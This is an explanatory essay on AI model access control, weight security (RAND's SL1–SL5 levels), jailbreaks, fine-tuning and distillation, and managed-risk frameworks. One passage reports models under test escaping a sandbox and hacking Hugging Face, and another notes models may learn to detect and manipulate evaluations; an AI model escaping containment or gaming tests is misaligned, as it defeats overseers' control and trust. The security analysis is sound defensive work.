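# Managed risk versus absolute security in controlling access to powerful AI models

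## What is being controlled, and what "secure" can mean

A developer controlling access to powerful AI models makes two linked decisions: who may use them and how heavily to guard them against everyone else. Both decisions matter more as models become useful for dangerous work, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Some people want security that would hold against a determined state. Others accept some risk for the sake of use, research and competition, and a third group holds that restriction does more harm than good. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes mistakes in both directions. A policy that is too loose can spread a dangerous model around the world with no way to retract it, and one that is too tight can hold up safety research and concentrate power over AI in a few hands.

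### Weights, safeguards and ways around them

An AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. Weights are worth stealing mainly because they cost far more to produce than to use. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published. It takes eight high-end Nvidia chips, at about $200,000 plus the cost of servers, and 405 gigabytes of memory to load the model in a reduced-precision form. A file of that size fits on a portable hard drive, and a user can rent the chips.

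Most users have hosted access, without a copy of the weights. The model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider, and users send requests through a chat page or a programming interface (API). With open weights, the developer publishes the weights file for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but that term properly requires more than published weights, and most developers of open-weight models don't release their training code and data.

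Safeguards are the measures that limit harmful use. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. They also monitor accounts and ban abusers. Developers use several layers because each one sometimes fails. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should have blocked. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. That figure comes from tests on 2025 systems, so it is better evidence that layered safeguards can fail than of how often they fail in any current product.

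Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It costs little compared with the original training and can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. It requires only a large number of the other model's answers, not its weights.

### Four forms of access

Access arrangements vary in which part of a model they expose, what users may do with it and who the users are. For control purposes, most fit one of four forms, which the table lists from most to least restrictive.

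| Form of access | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use by staff and test systems, if it keeps and reads the logs | The model, its safeguards and the test environment | Any person's or system's access |
| Vetted access, hosted | Requests and answers, tied to a checked identity and purpose | Safeguards and limits, user by user | One user's access, or the whole tier |
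| Public hosted use | Requests and answers, tied to an account that may reveal little about its owner | Safeguards and limits for everyone | Accounts, or the model as a whole |
| Open weights | Nothing that happens on a user's own machine | Later releases only, which users may ignore | Nothing, once copies exist |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that the risk of malicious use rises along this gradient. This is an informed judgement based on working groups, a survey and expert interviews, rather than a measurement of harm.

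A developer that keeps a model for internal use sets all the restrictions on it, but can still lose control of what the model does. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including unreleased ones. It had switched off the usual safeguards because it meant the models to stay in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment. They escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the cause five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. No outsider had misused or stolen the models, so stricter rules about who may use them would not have prevented it.

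Vetted access means that the developer checks a user's identity and purpose before granting access. These checks are useful because a classifier has the request but little information about the person making it, and in cybersecurity defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Hugging Face ran into this problem during its own investigation, when safeguards on proprietary models blocked its requests for help and it used a Chinese model for the forensic work. A developer that knows its users can relax the safeguards for some of them and keep the public version weaker. Each class of users with its own capabilities and checks is an access tier. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. It restricted its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns, while Fable 5, a general-access model,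 was modified to be less effective at hacking. In June the Trump administration restricted access to both models, which would have had little effect if the weights had been public.

Vetting and hosting are separate controls. A developer can vet people and then let them download the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) includes such "gated downloads" in the upper part of its middle tier. The developer then knows who received the file but has little control over what happens to it next.

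When a developer hosts a model for public use, it knows much less about who the users are but keeps its technical controls. According to Toh and Jain, it can monitor usage, cap the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual abusers, but anyone who saved the file can pass it on. The developer also can't make users install a fix. It has to rely on work done before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

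How much protection hosting provides is disputed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper against restricting open weights, cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove safeguards. The paper correctly notes that this weakness is not exclusive to open models. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who used one to remove a closed model's protections. But a provider can detect an attack on its own service and close the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. The main advantage of hosting is therefore that the developer can respond to an attack, provided it is watching for one.

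### Three routes to the wrong hands

There are three ways a dangerous capability can reach people the developer would never have approved: they steal the weights, they misuse their legitimate access, or someone else builds a model with the same capability.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief everything that open weights would, and the stolen model may be more capable than any that developers have published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

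Misuse through permitted access doesn't require a break-in. The user has an account, obtained honestly or by fraud, and either jailbreaks the model or splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Vetting reduces the number of people who can try this, but it doesn't stop a vetted person who turns out to be dishonest, or an outsider with a vetted person's password.

Reproduction is the route a developer can control least. Another group may train a comparable model independently, or it may speed up the work by distillation. In July 2026 senior US officials accused the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, among others, of distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* noted that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi's advanced abilities came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. If distillation contributed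 most, tighter control of accounts could lengthen the capability lag, the time before a freely available model matches a restricted one. If it contributed little, account controls would barely change the lag. Reproduction also bears on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow.

A measure that works perfectly on one of these routes can be useless on another. If a developer stored its weights in a vault that no state could open, a customer with a good jailbreak could still get harmful answers, and a rival laboratory could still train its own model. If the developer instead had a flawless classifier, someone who stole the weights could run the model without it. Even careful policy proposals can blur these distinctions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats copying a model's weights and distilling the model as a single threat, and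 lists secure hardware for the weights as one of the technical remedies. Such hardware may well prevent copying, but it doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers, and the hardware has to release those for the model to be useful.

### Absolute security and managed risk

Absolute security means no chance of theft or misuse. Hardly anyone who works on security thinks this is attainable for a system that people use. Adi Shamir, co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, gave the best-known statement of this view. The slides of his 2003 Turing Award lecture, which the blog Financial Cryptography transcribed in *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004), contain three laws. The first is "Absolutely secure systems do not exist". The second is that halving your vulnerability requires doubling your spending. The third is that attackers typically bypass cryptography instead of breaking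 it. This suggests that if an AI model's weights are encrypted, thieves will turn to the staff and machines that have to decrypt them.

Shamir had been giving this advice for years. Gillogly and Syverson (1995), in *Notes on Crypto '95 invited talks by R. Morris and A. Shamir*, record him telling an audience not to aim for perfect security, and "roughly" to double spending to halve risk. (Syverson wrote up the talk from memory and Shamir did not review the text.)

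If the second law holds and halving the risk always doubles the cost, then the chance of a successful attack, V, is inversely proportional to spending, S: V = k/S for some constant k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $10 million a year leaves a 10% yearly chance of theft. Reducing that chance to 5% then costs $20 million a year, 1% costs $100 million, and 0.1% costs $1 billion. No finite sum reduces it to zero. Kabay (2004), in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*, also concludes that security spending has diminishing returns.

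The same rule also suggests how much to spend. If a theft would do damage L, the expected total cost is S + kL/S, which is lowest when S = √(kL). With the numbers above and damage of $1 billion, the defender should spend about $32 million a year and accept a 3% chance of theft. For damage of $100 billion, the defender should spend about $316 million and accept a 0.3% chance. Damage a hundred times greater therefore justifies only ten times the spending, and some risk always remains. This calculation takes the rule of thumb much more literally than Shamir's "roughly" warrants. It also needs a finite figure for the damage, and someone who fears that a stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe may reject both that figure and the 0.3%.

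In practice, people who call for absolute security usually mean one of two things. The first is protection strong enough to stop the most capable states, which is the top level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Shamir was sceptical of this as a general aim. Threatpost's *'Fully Secure Systems Don't Exist'* reported him saying at a 2015 conference that stopping "the most sophisticated, NSA-type attacker" takes "totally unreasonable money". He was speaking about computer systems in general, though, and what counts as unreasonable depends on what the money protects. The second is withholding the model altogether. That ends misuse by customers, but a thief can still steal the file, and competitors can still build their own models.

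Managed risk, in the strict sense, means reducing risk to a tolerance stated in advance, accepting what remains, and openly weighing that remainder against the benefits of access. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this remainder in its glossary entry *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". In practice, AI developers rely largely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that they fix in advance and that trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold doesn't by itself measure how much risk remains after those safeguards are applied, so a developer can follow its framework faithfully and still not have managed risk in the strict sense.

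The US government had a similar argument after the Cold War. The Joint Security Commission (1994) reviewed security across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies for the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence. In the chapter *Approaching the Next Century*, the commission complained that planners had assumed an all-knowing enemy, designed for the worst case and treated cost as secondary. Its *Executive Summary* gives the example of classified documents in locked containers, inside locked strong rooms, inside secure buildings, inside fenced facilities with armed patrols.

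The Commission proposed risk management in place of the attempt to avoid all risk, and set out five steps:

1. Value the asset and judge the consequences of losing it.
2. Identify the threats to that particular asset.
3. Identify its vulnerabilities.
4. List the possible countermeasures, with their costs and trade-offs.
5. Weigh all of this against the acceptable level of risk and choose what to apply.

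The Commission counted the reduced flow of information to people who needed it as a cost, along with money. It admitted that the government could hardly make such a comparison at the time, because its accounting systems did not collect data on security costs. The Commission wanted more spending on vetting personnel and on information systems, so it was not arguing for less security across the board.

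The Commission also made an exception for failures as grave as terrorists using weapons of mass destruction or an enemy learning battle plans in advance. For these, it called for the "highest reasonably attainable standard of security", even when an attack is unlikely to succeed and protection is expensive. Both sides of the AI debate can therefore cite the Commission. If a frontier model's weights are like most government secrets, the Commission's five steps apply and it is sensible to accept some residual risk, but if they are closer to the battle plans, the exception applies and the cost of protection matters much less.

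## The case for security that could stop a state

The case for security that could stop a state starts from the fact that nobody can take back stolen model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) found that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) to run the model. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about 750 words of output, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

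The developer's safeguards are little help once the weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model without the classifiers and fine-tune away the refusals. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called such safeguards "effectively meaningless" for models with published weights, and the same applies to stolen ones. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both favour open weights, concede in joint guidance that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

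A defender has to stop every attempt to steal a model, because one successful theft is enough. RAND lists 38 ways to attack, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strong protection against one kind doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. The risk also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With invented numbers, a defence that stops 98% of attempts has about a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defender who notices one may close the hole that the next would have used. But RAND believes the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 serious operations a year, across all their targets.

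The harm from a theft also grows with the model's abilities. Losing a model that writes passable marketing copy is mostly a commercial problem. But if the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the thief can use it to attack that software, running as many copies as they have chips for.

The last step in the argument is that developers should start early, because some of the strongest protections could take years to put in place, as RAND warned in 2024. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force, an Institute for Security and Technology project drafting a technical standard for RAND's top security level, says it thinks companies will probably automate AI research before they reach that level. If protection takes three years to build, a developer that starts only when tests reveal a dangerous ability will hold a dangerous model for three years without adequate protection.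 Starting early could waste money if the dangerous abilities never arrive, but developers can't undo a theft that happens because they started late.

RAND notes that most of the advanced hacking groups it is concerned with go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, estimates based on detected attacks will understate how likely a state is to attack, and outsiders have to take much of this part of the case on trust.

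### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its scale from a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and matched a security level (SL) to each. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also needs everything in SL1 to SL3. The scale dates from 2024 and is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026), also from RAND, reprinted the definitions unchanged and extended the approach from model weights to research secrets.

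| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
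| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Restricted software for handling weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on outgoing data, device bans, four independent layers |
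| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good practice, and RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in them. The main difficulty at SL2 is applying the basics everywhere, since one forgotten server can undo the other protections. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

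SL3 adds protection against a dishonest employee, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's computer. The developer gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

At SL4 the developer can no longer trust ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It has to assume that the attacker knows of many flaws that the software's makers haven't found. One response is to use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while the answers to users are short, so a strict limit can make copying the weights very slow without blocking the answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether this works in practice and how much it would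 hinder legitimate use. Another response is confidential computing, in which specialised hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. SL4 also includes vetting investors and occasionally testing employees' integrity.

An SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker, and its specialists have expertise years ahead of anything public. To defend against such an attacker, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is in production use. It makes critical software and hardware itself or buys them from an extremely reliable source. It also makes every calculation by the model take the same time, so that spies can't learn anything from the timing. It usually puts security ahead of keeping the service running when the two conflict.

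RAND said in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", but it has since become more optimistic about one part of the problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models and concludes that builders could make them with proven technologies. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. The next steps it recommends are detailed design and prototyping, so a working facility is still some way off.

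A state might want more than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a valuable training technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A state that learned the technique would still need chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas it could use stolen weights immediately. But the technique could improve every model the state trained afterwards. Their measures for protecting research secrets from leading state hackers include strict travel policies, reporting of personal relationships and remote work only from approved locations. Anyone who wants to stop a state from stealing research secrets as well as weights has to defend placing restrictions like these on ordinary researchers.

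RAND's scale describes what it would probably take to stop a given attacker. RAND leaves it to others to decide which attackers to defend against, and doesn't claim that every leading model needs SL5.

### Nevo's national effort

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year programme that would make SL5 available if the country needed it. Besides theft, he worries that a hostile state could sabotage AI systems or secretly modify them, a danger that becomes more serious as the armed forces and critical industries come to depend on them.

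Nevo divides the work among agencies that already have relevant skills:

- **Software.** The National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA would give AI companies better methods of auditing their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools for replacing insecure components and for proving mathematically that software behaves as specified.
- **Hardware.** DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund chips and clusters that resist physical tampering and eavesdropping. The Commerce Department would trace components from factory to data centre and look for points where an adversary could interfere.
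- **Personnel.** CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency would design background checks for staff with sensitive access. This might require changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.
- **Facilities.** After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites and then full-scale SL5 data centres. The government would own them and run them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
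- **Testing and intelligence.** The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception. Intelligence agencies would share what they know about threats and speed up security clearances for company staff.

A private company can't achieve some of this security, however much it spends. No commercial testing firm can legally reproduce everything a foreign intelligence service would do, and a company can't clear its own staff to read classified warnings.

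Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't secure their systems well enough on their own. First, much of the harm from a compromised system would fall on people outside the company. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't will fall behind them.

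As evidence, he cites the companies' published commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was reading earlier versions of both frameworks, so they show what the companies promised then, not how well they guard their weights today. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on those documents, though. A company can care a great deal about protecting its intellectual property and still invest too little in security from the public's point of view, because it weighs only its own losses.

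Nevo wants "optionality", meaning tools that the government or industry could deploy quickly if AI became strategically important enough. He isn't asking companies to stop work until SL5 is ready, and he argues that developing these tools needn't slow AI progress. The SL5 Task Force likewise wants US companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

This plan is weakest in the period before activation. Nevo's pilot sites would run models but not carry out pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He suggests using them as emergency shelters for models found to be critical after they have been trained. By then, such a model has spent its whole training run on less secure machines, and a thief may already have a copy. To avoid this, a developer would have to predict the dangerous ability and secure the training cluster in advance, or postpone the training.

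### Withholding a model or delaying it

The nearest thing to a strict version of this view is postponement, the position that nobody should build a model until someone can protect it adequately.

Keeping a finished model from the public is a weaker measure than not training it, because a finished model has weights that a state could try to steal. Anthropic had described its Mythos model as too dangerous for general release, and in May 2026 it announced plans to release models with comparable hacking abilities once stronger safeguards were ready, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). In the meantime, a state could still try to steal the Mythos weights.

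Among the heads of leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has come closest to this position. In November 2026 he delayed pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights, and he may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei also wants regulators to have the power to block training when the risks are unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). His decision counts somewhat against Nevo's claim that competition stops companies from acting alone, but his call for legislation suggests that he doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

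Anthropic has not held this position consistently. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development of a dangerous model if a competitor already had a comparable one, according to TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a news summary. A reasonable argument for that exception is that if two companies hold equally dangerous models and only one pauses, a state can still steal the other's. Delay therefore works best when it covers every developer near the frontier, including foreign ones, and none of the proposals here explains how to achieve that.

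### Does "state-proof" security exist?

The main objection is that no security can stop a state. Some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an SL5-class attacker, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. When specialists disagree this widely, an SL5 label can't show whether a system would withstand an attack by a state.

Sceptics also doubt that any company would carry out the measures in full, because complete isolation and a trusted supply chain are so burdensome that a company is likely to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. A file in daily use is also much harder to protect than one in storage. RAND's 2026 design partly answers these points by setting out how a trained model could run under such conditions. But the design gives up much of the connectivity and flexibility that make a commercial service useful,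 roughly as the sceptics said SL5 would require.

Defenders of the term "state-proof" reply that it means theft is unlikely over a fixed period, not that it is impossible. One definition, from an online debate about SL5, requires an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. A fixed period makes sense because a stolen model is worth less once comparable ones are freely available. RAND's definitions are also probabilistic. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the class of attacker assigned to their level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

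This reply makes the term defensible, but the remaining risk is larger than "state-proof" suggests. If an operation has an 80 to 90% chance of failing, the chance of theft over two years is 10 to 20%. If four developers hold comparable models, each faces such an operation, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 34% when each faces a 10% risk and 59% when each faces a 20% risk. The argument from irreversibility requires only one theft, so the risk across the whole group matters more than the risk to any one company.

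Anyone who gives this reply also concedes most of the principle behind managed risk, because they set a tolerance in advance and accept the remaining risk. They don't openly weigh that risk against the benefits of access, and some advocates would leave out this step deliberately. These advocates choose the attacker first and design against it, even where that makes the model less useful, much as the Joint Security Commission recommended for its most serious cases. Those who fear a catastrophe will also want a tolerance far below 10%.

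A developer that delays training and later resumes it has still accepted some risk of theft, because the risk is zero only while the model doesn't exist. Amodei's stated test, whether Anthropic is "satisfied" with its progress, doesn't specify an acceptable probability of theft. A numerical target would be more transparent but hard to verify. RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. A developer that has seen no theft also can't tell whether its defences worked or a thief went unnoticed.

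## The case for managed risk

People who favour managed risk point out that a model can't protect anyone if nobody can use it. A criminal could use a model that finds flaws in hospital software to break in, but the software's makers could also use it to fix those flaws first. If the model is locked away, the flaws remain for anyone who finds them by other means. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, accordingly aims for models whose benefits to the world outweigh their downsides, rather than for models with no risk.

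The strength of this argument depends on what attackers can do without the model. If they have comparable tools, or soon will, withholding the model mainly hurts defenders. If the model is far more capable than anything else available, withholding it also limits what attackers can do, so defenders lose much less by waiting. Supporters of managed risk therefore need to estimate the marginal risk before they can say that release makes anyone safer.

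Security spending also has diminishing returns, as Shamir's rule of thumb suggests, which is a reason to spread it across several protections. Suppose theft and misuse would do equal damage, and the risk from each is k divided by the money spent on preventing it. A developer that splits a budget B evenly faces a total risk of k/(0.5B) + k/(0.5B), or 4k/B. If it spends 90% of the budget on preventing theft, the total is k/(0.9B) + k/(0.1B), or about 11k/B, nearly three times as much. If theft would do more damage than misuse, the developer should spend more on preventing it, but less than in proportion to the damage.

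Most models don't warrant the strictest treatment. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a rule strict enough for the largest of these models would burden users of the smallest for little gain. Google DeepMind (2025) says it designed its safety framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity". To do that, a developer needs a way to work out how dangerous a model is.

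### From threat scenario to revision

The full procedure has eight steps, though developers name and group them differently. Each step can be illustrated with one dangerous ability, that of finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing working attacks on them without human help.

The developer begins with a threat scenario, which describes an attacker, a target and the help the model would give. For example, a small criminal group might use the model to break into hospitals and demand a ransom. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe a similar real case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to automate reconnaissance, theft of login details and break-ins. The attacks potentially affected at least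 17 organisations, some in healthcare.

The developer then sets a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, quotes the two thresholds that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets for each danger. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too. A model that helps criminals write ransomware faster might be High, while one that can break into well-defended systems on its own might be Critical. Developers set thresholds in advance because a company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong motive to decide that the model is safe.

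The next step is evaluation. Testers might give the model a program with flaws that they know about but the public doesn't, then count how many it finds and can exploit. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that internal tests of Astra, an upcoming model, had shown significant advances in cybersecurity. Based on these tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It is sensible for a developer to strengthen its safeguards on such a finding, before it has proof of danger, because the proof might be a successful attack.

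Critics object, with good evidence, that tests can miss abilities that users later find. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best or prompting the model to reason step by step. METR found that only seven of the twelve company policies it compared included measures to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Users also make far more attempts than testers can. If a model can break into a certain system in 1% of attempts, testers who try ten times have less than a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while users who make 500 attempts between them have more than a 99% chance. Anthropic also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

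Developers can respond by leaving a margin for error. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now has "Tracked Capability Levels" below its critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, says these levels trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk is significant but not yet critical. But a margin becomes harder to keep as models approach the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

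Developers also rely on monitoring to catch what the tests missed. This is a reasonable answer to the critics for a hosted model, because the developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model when someone discovers a new ability, but it doesn't work for open weights. Toh and Jain add that an evaluation covers only the version tested, so it provides little evidence about copies that users have since altered or connected to other tools. A developer that takes managed risk seriously should therefore want much stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights than before hosting the same model.

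Once a model reaches the threshold, or may have reached it, the developer adds safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers, which it designed mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in mind:

1. Access controls adjust the other safeguards to the user, after checks on trustworthiness and purpose.
2. Classifiers scan requests and answers as the model produces them.
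3. Slower monitoring examines the answers afterwards. A cheap model can do the first scan and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. A response team looks for new jailbreaks and retrains the classifiers to block them.

The same layers would suit the hacking ability, although the developer would have to rely more on access controls, since classifiers can't easily tell defenders from attackers. It also has to strengthen the security of the weights, because these layers cover only hosted use.

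The developer next estimates the residual risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to use the model for serious attacks. Access checks turn away half of them, refusals and classifiers stop 90% of the rest, and monitoring catches 60% of those who get through. That leaves 20 people. If a quarter of them succeed only because of the model, it adds five successful attacks a year. At $4 million each, the residual risk is $20 million a year, compared with $1 billion without safeguards.

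This estimate holds only if the layers fail independently, but someone who can get past a classifier is probably also better than average at hiding from the monitors. If monitoring catches only 20% of such people, the residual risk doubles to $40 million. An average also obscures rare attacks, such as one that shuts down a power grid, so the developer has to examine the worst cases separately.

To decide whether to release a model, the developer compares the residual risk with its tolerance and with the benefits of access. With a tolerance of $30 million a year, the model would pass if monitoring caught 60% of these attackers and fail if it caught 20%. The developer could hire skilled hackers to try to evade its monitors and find out which figure is closer to the truth. It could also limit the release, for example by giving the public a weaker version and vetted defenders the full one. At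 Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for release relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks.

After release, the developer can check whether its estimates were right by monitoring how the model is used. It can look for accounts that repeatedly probe the same program, and investigate when a real attack appears to have involved its model. It also has to monitor its own test systems, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

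The last step is revision. If monitoring catches fewer attackers than the developer assumed, the developer can tighten the checks, improve the classifiers or withdraw the ability from some users. Companies also revise the framework itself, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. A company can revise its framework to reflect what it has learned, but also to escape an inconvenient promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

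### Where the frameworks differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, but they watch for different dangers and judge the remaining risk differently. The table uses the dangers that METR listed for version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment |
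| Levels | Two for weapons, one for each other danger | High and Critical | Tracked (for some dangers) and Critical |
| How the company judges remaining risk | It publishes its view of whether the benefits justify the risk | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | It decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the dangers in an earlier version of its policy. The hacking ability in the example above could trigger stronger safeguards under the other two frameworks without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability. The company evidently acts on dangers its thresholds omit. This is reassuring about its judgement, but it means outsiders can't use the thresholds to predict when it will restrict a model.

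The three companies also guard the weights of more dangerous models more heavily. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, though it doesn't promise to reach that level regardless of what its competitors do. Google DeepMind has raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, which Nevo had criticised as too low, but it isn't meant to stop a state.

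A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies parts of the company's approach to legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and a separate step for deciding whether to accept a risk. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

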